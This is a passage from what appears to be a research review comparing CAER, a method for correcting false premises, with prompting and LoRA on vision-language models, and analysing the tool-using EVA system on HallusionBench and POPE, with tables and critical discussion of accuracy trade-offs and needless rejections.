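Liu and colleagues compared CAER with Zhang and colleagues' prompt and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small modules added to the model. Each cell shows the correction rate followed by ordinary accuracy, both in per cent.

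| Model | Unaltered | Prompt to check | CAER | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 22.4 / 69.7 | 46.1 / 65.0 | 82.5 / 58.3 | 86.2 / 62.6 |
| LLaVA-OV2-8B | 18.4 / 65.2 | 41.5 / 52.5 | 81.4 / 54.7 | 85.1 / 61.6 |
| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | 24.6 / 70.0 | 68.1 / 61.5 | 82.0 / 56.3 | 85.5 / 62.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59.0 / 57.5 | 65.5 / 52.6 | 81.3 / 52.1 | 91.1 / 53.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.4 / 72.5 | 71.5 / 67.8 | 81.3 / 59.9 | 85.1 / 66.2 |
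| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.4 / 74.3 | 67.4 / 72.9 | 81.2 / 55.9 | 85.7 / 65.5 |

(The paper's text gives CAER's correction rate for InternVL3-8B as 78.35%, not 82.5%.)

All three remedies raised the correction rate of every model and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions. Even the prompt, which involves no training, lowered that accuracy by 1 to 13 points. CAER lowered it by 5 to 18 points, which Liu and colleagues call a slight decrease and attribute mainly to imperfect labels. LoRA did better than CAER on both measures for all six models, but CAER trains about a seventh as many parameters and takes much less time.

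The paper gives over-refusal rates only for the unaltered models, where they range from 0.5% to 5.7%. CAER's rate is probably much higher. In a separate test of the router's training, the final settings scored 82.4% on ordinary questions and 78.9% on false premises. If these are the shares that the router classified correctly, it sends about 18% of ordinary questions to the vectors meant for corrections. If the model then rejected the premise of all of these and answered the others as before, InternVL3-8B's accuracy on ordinary questions would fall from 69.7% to 57.4%, close to the 58.3% reported. Qwen3-VL-8B's would fall to 59.7%, close to the 59.9% reported. Needless rejections could therefore explain nearly all of the drop in accuracy in these two models, although other wrong answers would lower the scores in the same way.

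The task in a second dataset is closer to checking a detection. Liu and colleagues paired agricultural photos with true and false claims, and the models had to say whether each claim was consistent with its photo. The table gives the percentage of false claims each model rejected, then the percentage of true claims it accepted.

| Model | Unaltered | CAER | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 69.5 / 72.6 | 70.1 / 72.6 | 82.2 / 72.6 |
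| LLaVA-OV2-8B | 52.8 / 89.3 | 84.8 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 80.2 |
| LLaVA-OV1.5-8B | 52.8 / 88.3 | 86.8 / 53.8 | 82.2 / 78.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89.9 / 57.8 | 79.2 / 62.4 | 84.3 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.4 / 77.7 | 81.7 / 64.5 | 81.7 / 79.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.6 / 68.0 | 77.7 / 72.6 | 81.7 / 84.3 |

The unaltered models differ mainly in how readily they object. The average of their two scores, the share of false claims rejected and the share of true claims accepted, is between 69% and 74% for all of them. CAER made LLaVA-OV2-8B reject far more false claims but also far more true ones, and its average fell slightly, from 71% to 70%. Across the six models, the averages with CAER range from 70% to 75%, so CAER mostly changed how readily the models object. The averages with LoRA range from 77% to 83%, so LoRA made the models better at telling true claims from false ones.

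These labels aren't very reliable, because two other vision-language models chose and labelled the claims. CAER's larger gains on the first dataset may also have come from the router learning to recognise GPT-4o mini's wording, since that model had altered the false-premise questions. Testing a router that received only the question would help check this, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

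### Gathering more evidence

Lei, Chen and Liu (2026), in *EVA*, try to improve the evidence itself. Their system adds no training and works in five steps:

1. The model decides whether it needs tools. If it doesn't, it answers directly.
2. Otherwise, it plans which tools to run. They include programs that find objects, read text and interpret charts.
3. It examines the results and runs further tools if they are incomplete, irrelevant or uncertain.
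4. It drafts an answer from the results.
5. It checks the draft against the results and revises it if they disagree.

The main test was HallusionBench, a set of questions and images designed to mislead models. EVA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 46.4 to 54.4 and InternVL3-14B's from 55.1 to 58.8. GPT-5.5's score rose less, from 62.3 to 64.4. EVA also increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average time per answer from 4.4 to 9.8 seconds, although the model used tools on only about a fifth of the questions.

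Lei and colleagues then removed parts of the system and compared it with simpler ways of using the same tools.

| Version, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HallusionBench score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.4 |
| Without the decision to skip tools | 53.5 |
| Without further rounds of tools | 51.3 |
| Without the consistency check | 50.6 |
| Without further rounds or the check | 48.6 |
| Separate baseline: one round of tools, no check | 52.1 |
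| Separate baseline: EVA's evidence, ordinary self-revision | 53.1 |

EVA's consistency check seems to contribute most, followed closely by the further rounds of tools. But the baseline with one round of tools and no check scored 3.5 points higher than EVA without those two parts, perhaps because the baseline made about one tool call per question, far more than EVA. The gain from the two parts is therefore smaller when EVA is compared with this baseline than with its own reduced version. With the same evidence, EVA beat ordinary self-revision by only 1.3 points.

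On POPE, EVA barely changed the two open models' overall accuracy, but it raised false positives for one and lowered them for the other. The precision and recall figures imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly reported about 38 of 1,500 absent objects on its own and about 76 with EVA, while it missed about 60 fewer of the present ones. InternVL3-14B's false positives fell from about 111 to 78, but it missed about 35 more of the present objects. As with CAER on the agricultural photos, much of the effect was a change in how readily the model said "Yes". GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.6%, but Lei and colleagues don't report its false positives and misses separately.

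EVA's consistency check also has a weakness that matters for false detections. In their notation, the final answer is

$$a = h_\theta(q, E, a_{\text{syn}}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $E$ the tool results and $a_{\text{syn}}$ the draft. The image isn't among the inputs. If the object finder reported a person in the empty driveway and the draft said there was nobody there, the check would find a contradiction and could change the right answer to match the false report. The model can examine the image when it decides whether to run more tools, but it would have to doubt the detection at that point. Lei and colleagues examined 50 of EVA's failures by hand and traced 11 of them to tool results that were wrong or insufficient.
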